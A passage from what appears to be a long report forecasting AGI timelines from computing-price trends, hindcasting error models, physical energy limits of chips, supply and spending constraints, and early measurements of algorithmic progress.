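| Computers (Nordhaus) | 1980–2006 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000–2005 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2005–2015 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 0.014 | 21 |
| GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–2015 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
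| GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 0.08 | 3.7 |
| Cheapest hardware (AI Impacts, from Carey) | up to 2017 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 3.0 to 4.8 |
| AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

### What counts as an operation, and whose price

Some of the variation comes from the number format. A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and AI developers often train with shorter numbers than other users of floating-point arithmetic need. Epoch AI adjusts for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. A series that counted raw operations would rise faster while formats kept getting shorter. For example, going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers could allow eight times as many operations, an increase of 0.9 orders of magnitude. Over a decade,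 that would add 0.09 orders a year to the slope, but very few bits would be left to remove in the next decade.

Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs using 32-bit numbers and say the trend is similar in other formats. If so, number format does not fully explain why their GPU rate for 2015 to 2022 is half the rate implied by the P100 and the GB300 over an overlapping period. Their rate also describes a broad collection of GPUs, while the other is based on only two of Nvidia's data-center chips.

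The price is complicated too. Epoch AI uses what the first owner pays for the chip, excluding the rest of the server. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so their price is the cost of having the chips made, without the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay. Google's TPU v6e therefore has almost six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100. A customer who rents the TPU from Google gets less performance per dollar than this, because the rent includes Google's margin. In 2018, Carey thought that renting computation in the cloud probably cost ten times what Google paid for the same computation internally.

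A constant tenfold markup would delay the date at which a renter could afford a given computation by about six years at Epoch AI's rate, but it wouldn't change the slope of the price trend, as a changing markup would. Coyle and Hampton found that the rent for two popular types of Amazon cloud computer in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Competition can remove a margin only once, but in a price series the resulting fall looks just like technical progress.

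### A century at different rates

The next table shows what constant doubling times would produce. The last column gives the time needed to get from Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP if budgets and algorithms stay the same.

| Doubling time (years) | Gain after 20 years (orders of magnitude) | Gain after a century (orders of magnitude) | Wait for the evolution anchor (years) |
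|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 20 | 71 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 95 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 12 | 119 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 190 |

All four doubling times are within the range measured since 1945. Over 20 years, projections from the fastest and slowest differ by 2.5 orders of magnitude, which a large increase in spending could offset. Over a century, the gap grows to 12.5 orders, too large for any budget to offset.

Even a single series leaves a wide range of projections. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years for the doubling time of AI chips. Doubling every 1.4 years gives about 21 orders of magnitude in a century and reaches the evolution anchor in 67 years. Doubling every 2.3 years gives about 13 orders of magnitude in a century and reaches the anchor in 109 years. The interval covers only the statistical error in fitting a line to twelve quarters of data, and the projections assume that the line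 continues. At the GPU rate for 2015 to 2022, the wait is about 175 years.

The price of computation fell by roughly 15 orders of magnitude between 1945 and 2025, based on Nordhaus's series and later ones for GPUs and AI chips, which measure slightly different things. The evolution anchor is 14 orders away, so reaching it through cheaper hardware alone would mean repeating nearly all of that fall.

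### Testing extrapolation on past data

A forecaster can test this kind of projection on technologies whose later prices are already known. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Their method, called hindcasting, was to pick a year in the past, fit a formula to the earlier data, and compare its forecasts with the costs recorded afterwards. They repeated this for other starting years, technologies and formulas.

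One formula that Nagy and colleagues tested was a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under this law, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A third formula, which combined the two, matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict the future.

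The two laws performed so similarly because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If the price falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and production doubles every three years, the price also falls by a fixed percentage each year. For the same reason, agreement between the two laws is little reassurance that a forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

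Nagy and colleagues found that errors grew at an increasing pace as forecasts reached further ahead. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rises by about 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about five, which gave a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

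### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a method for calculating such errors in advance. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Their model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. This is called a random walk because the shocks accumulate, so a bad year permanently raises the level from which later progress starts. With a straight line fitted to past prices, by contrast, the forecast returns to the line after a bad year.

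To forecast the cost t years ahead, one takes the latest cost and adds t times the average change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will occur in each of the t years, which adds K²t to the variance of the error. The drift is also only an estimate from m noisy years, with a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by t multiplies this variance by t². Together they give

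variance of the error = K²(t + t²/m)

(There is also a correction for having to estimate K, which is small unless m is small.)

With 50 years of data, the expression in brackets is 10 + 2 = 12 for a forecast ten years ahead and 100 + 200 = 300 for one a century ahead. The century forecast has 25 times the variance, so its typical error is five times as large. Future shocks account for most of the variance at ten years, but at a century two-thirds of it comes from uncertainty about the true slope, which only a longer record can reduce.

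The error in orders of magnitude depends on K, which varies by technology. For the cost of a transistor, Farmer and Lafond estimated a K of 0.24 in natural logarithms, or about 0.1 orders of magnitude, and a drift of 0.22 orders a year. With 50 years of data, the typical error would be 0.36 orders for a forecast ten years ahead and 1.8 orders for one a century ahead. Memory chips were more volatile, with a K of 0.38, so the typical error a century ahead would be 2.9 orders.

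Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They used only five yearly changes for each forecast so that they could make many forecasts from short records. Their main test included 6,391 forecasts, none more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model fitted well once they allowed for autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years, as expected if the drift stays roughly constant.

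Including the autocorrelation raises the typical error in a century-long forecast for transistors to about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The expected change is 22 orders, so a margin of two typical errors either way gives a range of 17 to 27. Even the low end is more than the 14 orders the evolution anchor requires. If the model held for a century, noise in the trend would therefore not be a serious problem for the upper bound.

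There are several reasons to doubt that a century-long forecast would hold. Farmer and Lafond report that including forecasts of more than 20 years made very little difference to their results, but they couldn't test one for a century. Most of their records cover less than 25 years, and the longest, for milk, covers 79. In forecasts of more than about 11 years, they found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted, which could make an upper bound too early. They also removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because they had not improved by a statistically significant amount. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Removing them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over each technology's full record, including the years they were trying to forecast. Their results therefore probably understate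 how often a promising trend fails to continue.

Farmer and Lafond also mention, as Nagy and colleagues do, that a constant exponential may describe computing only over limited periods. They suggest 50 years or less, because the rate of improvement has increased over longer periods. Bostrom's limit is stricter, at about fifteen years. An increase in the rate makes an upper bound safer, but it is also evidence that the rate isn't fixed and could presumably fall.

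### The end of Dennard scaling

Farmer and Lafond's data included several breaks in trends, which they counted in their error estimates. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For computing, though, a break in the mid-2000s was large enough to change the answer to this report's question.

As transistors shrank, the power each one used fell in proportion to its area, a pattern called Dennard scaling after the engineer Robert Dennard. Manufacturers could therefore put twice as many on a chip of the same size without making it use more power or produce more heat. Around 2004 the pattern ended, and although transistors kept shrinking, packing more of them onto a chip now made it hotter. Coyle and Hampton write that clock speed, which sets the pace of a chip's calculations, stopped rising at about this time.

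Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. More cores speed up jobs that can be split into parts and done at the same time, but not jobs in which each step depends on the last. In benchmark tests, CPU speed on single tasks improved more slowly after 2005, while the number of tasks CPUs could complete in a given time kept growing at about the old rate until around 2015. Transistor counts kept doubling after Dennard scaling ended, but the benefit to buyers did not grow as it had before.

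Someone in 2006 who extended Nordhaus's rate since 1980 to 2022 would have expected the price of computation to fall by about 4.4 orders of magnitude, or 28,000-fold. At the rates Coyle and Hampton measured, it fell about eightfold on CPUs and 70-fold on GPUs. The comparison is imperfect, since Nordhaus priced whole computers and the later figures are for chips alone. But even for GPUs, the forecast would have overestimated the decline by 2.6 orders of magnitude after 16 years, although it was based on a quarter of a century of rapid improvement.

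The random walk formula could not have predicted this because it treats the drift as fixed. It allows for error in measuring the drift, but not for the possibility that a physical relationship behind it stops holding. An engineer who understood why chips could use more transistors without overheating might have made a better forecast than a statistician with a perfect record of prices.

### Exponentials that turn out to be S-curves

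A gradual slowdown is harder to detect than a break. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate equals the initial rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling still to go. The growth rate is therefore 99% of its initial value at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10%, and 50% at the halfway point.

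If price-performance started out growing by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, it would take between six and seven years to rise from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it. At the start of that period, the growth rate would have fallen by only a tenth, which ordinary year-to-year variation in prices could easily hide. By the end, price-performance could at most double again. A forecaster could therefore have many decades of nearly perfect exponential data without knowing whether the growth rate would halve within ten years or growth would continue for another century. To tell which, the forecaster would need some knowledge of the ceiling, such as the physical limits on computation.

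*Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves are consistent with the history of transistor performance. The number of components on a chip first doubled every year, then every 18 months, then every two years. This slowdown fits an S-curve, but it also fits a trend that slowed a couple of times for unrelated reasons and is now steady. Complex systems can also grow in several phases, with a new S-curve beginning as the previous one levels off, so the overall trend could continue after one technology levels off.

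### Would the trend survive different circumstances?

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who has written about AI forecasts, suggested another way to judge a trend. Supporters of a trend often point out that it continued through upheavals, which they don't count among its causes. If they are right, the trend should also hold with more upheavals or different ones. For example, Ray Kurzweil's account of accelerating progress covers the whole history of life on Earth, including its meteor impacts. A few more impacts should therefore not have changed the trend, and if they would have, the account leaves something out.

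Moore's law does fairly well on this test. Recessions seem to have had little effect on it. Political change is a harder case, because there is some evidence that communist countries' own computer industries never achieved a similar trend. Perhaps the law should be limited to the claim that computation gets steadily cheaper in a market economy, which is a substantial condition for a projection over a century.

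The test is harder when a condition that held throughout the record, such as rising demand, changes. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending can't rise fifteenfold every three years for long. If Wright's law explains falling costs, they will fall more slowly once production stops growing exponentially, whereas under Moore's law they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues could not tell which law is right, because their database had too few technologies whose production had stopped growing exponentially. We therefore can't learn from their tests what would happen to the price of computation if people stopped buying more of it each year.

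The price of computation in Nordhaus's series barely changed for almost a century before 1945, even though inventors were improving calculating machines and sales were rising. Manufacturers made about 6,700 machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The rapid fall in price began with electronic computing and could end with it, since earlier efforts to make calculation cheaper had no similar effect.

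### A trend that has outlived its technologies

The best argument for a long extrapolation is that the price of computation kept falling while the machines changed completely. Nordhaus lists seven stages: manual calculation, mechanical machines, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. The last three cover the whole period of rapid progress. The price fell by at least 0.09 orders of magnitude a year in every decade he examined after 1945. Prices were falling quickly well before Moore described the trend in transistors, so Moore's law in the strict sense cannot be the whole cause. When one technology reached its limits, engineers had strong reasons to look for another and found one.

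The rise of the GPU looks like a recent example. When CPUs stopped getting much cheaper, AI developers moved to GPUs, which were still getting cheaper. Someone who objected in 2005 that CPU clock speeds could not keep rising would have been right, but this would have been a poor argument that computation would soon stop getting cheaper for AI developers.

How much the switch from CPUs to GPUs sustains the price trend depends on how quickly users make it. Coyle and Hampton combined their CPU and GPU series into a single index for 2015 to 2022. If GPUs make up only a few percent of use, the price of computation fell by 0.02 orders of magnitude a year. If they make up about half by the end, it fell by 0.08. Using shares from a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers gave 0.06. AI training runs almost entirely on GPUs and similar chips, so a forecaster of AGI can use the GPU series, which fell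 faster. But choosing the cheapest technology in hindsight can always make a long trend look smoother, and a forecaster has to name the next technology in advance or assume that there will be one.

That assumption has only a few precedents. Since 1945 computing has moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and from transistors to microprocessors, and each time computers were using the new technology before the old one disappeared. Transistors appear in Nordhaus's data in 1956, five years before the last vacuum tubes, and microprocessors in 1971, eight years before the last machines built from separate transistors. GPUs and AI chips are a smaller change than either. They arrange silicon transistors differently to suit a particular kind of work, so they depend on the same shrinking transistors as CPUs. Microprocessors have been in use for 55 years, more than twice as long as either of the technologies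 before them.

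## Physical and economic limits on cheaper computation

Past prices cannot show where the decline in the price of computation must end, but physical and economic constraints give some idea of how much further it could fall. Chips run on electricity, and some steps in a computation must turn a minimum amount of that energy into heat. Since electricity costs money, this minimum would limit how cheap computation could become even if chips cost nothing to make.

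### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Take one bit of memory that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. At temperature T, that means releasing heat of at least

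E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the same figure. A colder chip would need less energy per erasure, but refrigerating it would use at least as much energy as it saved.

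Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, because the operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, and loses a little more information along the way. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

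### Why conventional chips should stop earlier

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, which represents each bit as an electric charge and loses the charge's energy as heat when the bit changes. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient these chips could become from the combined energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them.

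A transistor that used only Landauer's minimum would often flip at random because of heat. Ho and colleagues thought a reliable one would need 10 to 100 times as much energy, and allowed a range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical floor at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, although neural networks could run below it because they tolerate some errors.

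Each FLOP also requires many transistor switches. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them, or about 30, switch at a time. Real processors need many more transistors to control the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. Ho and colleagues allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit FLOP.

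The energy for the wires is

E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per meter of wire (the charge it takes up per volt), L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per FLOP, and V the voltage. Smaller transistors shorten the wires, but capacitance per meter has barely changed in over a decade. Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would save a factor of 49. At low voltages, however, transistors don't switch off properly, and the current that leaks through them wastes energy. Ho and colleagues took 0.1 volts as the lowest practical value. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, voltage has effectively stopped falling.

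Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times to get a distribution of possible limits, centered on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. The energy per multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the possible improvement within one standard deviation ranges from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

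These figures may be optimistic, because the only wires they include are the short ones inside the arithmetic units. According to the same paper, reading one 16-bit number from external memory on current hardware uses about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation the chip then performs on it. Chips reduce this energy use by reusing each number many times, but they can't eliminate it.

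*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves much less room for improvement. It puts the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation, which would allow only a sevenfold improvement over the H100. It cites two sources, but one of them, Ho and colleagues, doesn't support that figure, since their central estimate works out at about 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. Forethought used Ho and colleagues' figure of a 200-fold improvement in 2025.

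The table converts these gains into years using two published rates of improvement. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies a doubling about every two years. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs over a longer period.

| Ceiling | Gain left (orders of magnitude) | Years at 40% a year | Years at a doubling every 2.7 years |
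|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, one standard deviation low | 1.6 | 11 | 14 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 2.3 | 16 | 21 |
| CMOS, one standard deviation high | 3.0 | 21 | 27 |
| Landauer's limit, ten erasures per FLOP | 6.5 | 44 | 58 |

The H100 came out in 2022, so conventional chips would reach the central estimate of the efficiency ceiling between 2038 and 2043, with a wider range of 2033 to 2049. These dates assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate up to the ceiling. If it follows an S-curve instead, improvement would slow well before then.

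### How small a transistor can get

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* also tried to use transistor size to estimate when GPU progress will end. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the improvement. The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. Transistors stop shrinking between 0.7 and about 3 nanometers, partly because electrons tunnel through barriers only a few atoms thick. After that, designers can still divide the same number of transistors into more cores, until each core has too few to work well.

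In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Overall, the projections have progress ending between 2027 and 2035, with a top speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU.

These speeds are for 32-bit numbers and exclude tensor cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. With tensor cores and 16-bit numbers, the H100 already ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2022. Even at the transistor limit, designers can therefore still get more useful computation by arranging transistors better for a particular job. The model also leaves out three-dimensional chips. On the other hand, it assumes that transistors keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years, and Epoch AI acknowledges that research budgets can't grow exponentially forever.

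The model doesn't give a reliable limit on price. In comments on *Predicting GPU performance*, its developers said they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. They give a rough figure of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but this is the total FLOP one such GPU would perform in its assumed three-year life, so they seem to have forgotten to divide by its price. At $10,000 per GPU, the figure would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

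Progress since then suggests a slowdown but doesn't show when it will end. Veedrac, a blogger, argued in 2021 that transistor density could still increase 20-fold to 100-fold. In *The pace of progress 4 years later*, he found that the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than in 2021. The fast memory built into processors had hardly shrunk, and the next generation was expected to bring an improvement of less than 20%. An industry roadmap had delayed one miniaturization milestone from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac could not tell whether scaling had plateaued or manufacturers had found easier ways to improve chips first.

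### From energy to price

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for $30,000 in August 2023, and calculate that the electricity to run it for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If later chips were free but no more energy-efficient, computation would become about 11 times cheaper. If they were also 207 times as efficient, it would become about 2,200 times cheaper, a gain of 3.3 orders of magnitude.

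That is the limit for conventional chips, assuming a constant electricity price and the central estimate of efficiency. If the price of computation fell by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, it would reach that limit in about 22 years. Cotra's Bio Anchors assumed a much higher limit, about six orders of magnitude from 2020. Training entirely with 4-bit numbers could raise the limit by up to 1.2 orders of magnitude, but only once.

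### Ways past the ceiling

Ho and colleagues exclude several technologies that might do better, the most radical of which is reversible computing. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so it would not apply to a computer that always kept enough information to work backwards from its outputs to its inputs. The circuits would also have to charge and discharge slowly, to recover the energy in each charge instead of turning it into heat. Ho and colleagues say this would take a substantial redesign of the hardware.

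Optical computers would carry information with light, which avoids charging long wires. Analogue computers represent numbers as continuous quantities such as current, so one component can do the work of many digital switches, though less accurately. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* describes a target of 100 to 10,000 times less energy per operation than today's systems, using devices beyond digital CMOS.

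Three-dimensional stacking puts several layers of circuits on top of one another, which shortens the wires and fits more transistors into the same area. It also makes heat harder to remove, because each layer adds transistors but hardly any outer surface. An H100 already produces up to 700 watts from about 8 square centimeters of silicon.

Nobody can reliably predict when any of these technologies will arrive. Veedrac later thought he had been too optimistic about new kinds of memory, several of which had looked promising in 2021 but had produced little news since. He concluded that having ten candidate technologies had helped less than he expected, and that the most ordinary solution usually wins. He still considered it too early to judge three-dimensional stacking. The CMOS ceiling is therefore the safer one to use for an upper bound.

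### Factories, memory and power

Cheaper computation also depends on factories that keep getting more expensive. According to Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The price of computation can still fall if a factory's output grows faster than its cost, but the manufacturer then has to sell all that output. Each generation therefore needs a larger market, and fewer companies can afford to compete. A single company, TSMC, now makes nearly all leading AI chips.

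Rock's law, under which the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, can't continue for a century. Starting from $20 billion today, the cost would reach about $640 billion in 20 years. In about 70 years it would exceed the world's annual output, even if that output, now roughly $110 trillion, grew by 5% a year. Before then, either factory costs must grow more slowly or manufacturers must stop building new generations of factories.

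Memory is a more immediate problem. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make most of it. In December 2025 a Micron executive, quoted in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), described the memory shortage as "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

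Some of that increase may disappear when the shortage ends, but Veedrac's figures suggest a lasting problem. The density of ordinary memory chips now doubles only about once a decade, or 0.03 orders of magnitude a year. If the price of memory fell no faster than that, and computation still required as much memory, even free processors would reduce component costs by only 37%. Price-performance would then improve more slowly long before processors reached their physical limits. Manufacturers are planning three-dimensional memory cells, which might prevent this.

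Power is growing scarce because the number of chips is increasing faster than their efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Efficiency has risen 1.4-fold a year, so each quarter's new chips need about 1.8 times as much electricity as those sold a year earlier. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and thought that share could perhaps rise 100-fold. At 1.8-fold a year, the share would rise that much in less than eight years. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people can build power plants.

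### Spending and the argument for a slowdown

Spending on AI has grown much faster than chips have improved. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is increasing its spending threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at its current rate, it would equal world output in less than six years.

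*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out what happens when training budgets stop growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The data center it planned to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, with about 160 times the total speed. Total speed would thus grow 3.55-fold a year, while price-performance improved only about 1.4-fold a year. Bigger budgets made up the difference. The largest training systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion.

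At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the post describes as borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it describes as unlikely unless AI has become much more capable by then. Once budgets level off, training computation can grow only as fast as price-performance. Training computation would increase about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

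Two other constraints point to a slowdown at around the same time. Training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length by around 2027. Larger projects also take longer to build. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about six months, building a data center one to two years, and building a chip factory four to five. Investors want to see returns at each stage before paying for the next, so these delays would postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

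The main reply is that AI may earn enough to pay for larger systems. *Slowdown After 2028* explicitly assumes that AI will not have had a transformative commercial success by about 2029. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would need outside money to continue. But its August case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Builders can also shorten delays. For example, xAI completed its Colossus data center in 122 days.

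A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that growth after the slowdown would be faster than the post projects. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and the chips improve 1.2-fold a year, available computation grows 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. Others expected chip designers' profit margins to fall. The post's author replied that eliminating these margins would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, a one-time reduction that would save less than three years.

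Investors willing to spend more would not delay the slowdown by much. If the cost of a system keeps growing 2.35-fold a year, it will rise from $770 billion in 2030 to $10 trillion in about 2033. AI itself could speed up chip design and construction, but an upper bound on AGI's arrival can't rely on that without assuming that AI can already do much of what AGI would do. A slowdown is therefore likely within about ten years if AGI has not arrived first, and whether it starts in 2028 or 2033 matters little to a forecast that covers a century.

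### How much computation these limits allow

Physical limits on efficiency and the energy supply together determine the most computation anyone could do in a year. Ho and colleagues calculated that all the energy the world used in 2021 would be enough for about 10³⁵ 16-bit FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a higher ceiling because it assumes 4-bit numbers and about 100 times as much energy, equal to 1% of what the Earth radiates into space. The table compares both with the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. The table's last row uses the assumptions behind the top of GATE's range.

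| Efficiency | Energy supply | FLOP per year | Time to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, 16-bit | All the energy the world used in 2021 | 10³⁵ | 1 million years |
| Central estimate, 4-bit | 1% of the Earth's energy | 2 × 10³⁸ | 500 years |
| Two standard deviations high, 4-bit | All of the Earth's energy | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 2 to 3 months |

Only the last row makes the evolution anchor feasible, and it would leave no energy for anything else on Earth. Forethought estimates that the energy used by AI chips could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. Adding the 6.5 orders between current chips and Landauer's limit gives 11.5, which also falls short of the 14 between Grok 4 and the anchor. A project could gain a little more by using a larger share of the world's chips.

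Money limits the size of training runs much sooner than energy does. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a $140 billion system in 2028 could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By then, five years of progress would have used up about 0.7 of the 3.3 orders of magnitude by which computation on conventional chips could become cheaper. The remaining 2.6 would raise the largest run on the same budget to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or about 3 × 10³² with 4-bit numbers. A budget a hundred times larger, $14 trillion, would raise these figures to 2 × 10³³ and 3 × 10³⁴. All of them are far below the evolution anchor.

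The time training takes may set an even lower limit. Training steps must run one after another, and larger models need more of them. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated in 2024 that the resulting delays would cap training runs on current GPU systems at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This cap applies to training one large network in the usual way, and might not affect a simulation of evolution, which could test many small brains at once.

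How much these ceilings matter depends on R. If 10³⁰ FLOP is enough to build AGI, a very well-funded project could probably afford it with conventional chips, and the date depends on how quickly prices fall and budgets grow. If AGI takes 10⁴¹ FLOP and nothing replaces conventional chips, cheaper hardware will never be enough. The ceilings don't imply a date in either case, because chipmakers could achieve the remaining 2.3 orders of magnitude in efficiency by 2038, take until 2060 if new factories become too expensive, or stop halfway.

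## Measurements of algorithmic progress

Even if conventional chips can make computation only about 3.3 orders of magnitude cheaper, better methods could still reduce the amount a project needs. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and researchers have measured how quickly it happened in the past. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the accumulated saving from algorithmic progress.

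If the requirement falls by a orders of magnitude a year while affordable computation grows by g, the waiting time becomes

t = (log R − log C) / (g + a)

A widely used estimate for language models is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, which makes *a* about 0.48. That is about three times the 0.15 a year that Shulman and Bostrom used for prices. Combining the two rates cuts the wait from 40 years to under ten in the invented example, and from 95 years to 23 for the evolution anchor. But published values of *a* run from about 0.2 to 1.8, and they don't all measure the same thing.

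### Logic puzzles, chess and photographs

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an early study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem), chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming (a kind of optimization problem), and machine learning. Grace subtracted hardware's approximate contribution from total progress and estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. For example, chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades, and hardware seemed to explain about half of that.

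Grace warned that people tend to write about the algorithms that have improved most. In SAT competitions, which publish results whether or not they are impressive, programs improved by 5% to 15% a year. Surveys that chose their problems in hindsight showed much faster progress. The same concern applies to language models, since researchers study them largely because they have improved so much.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made a cleaner measurement on image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 published models and compared how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the computation required had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

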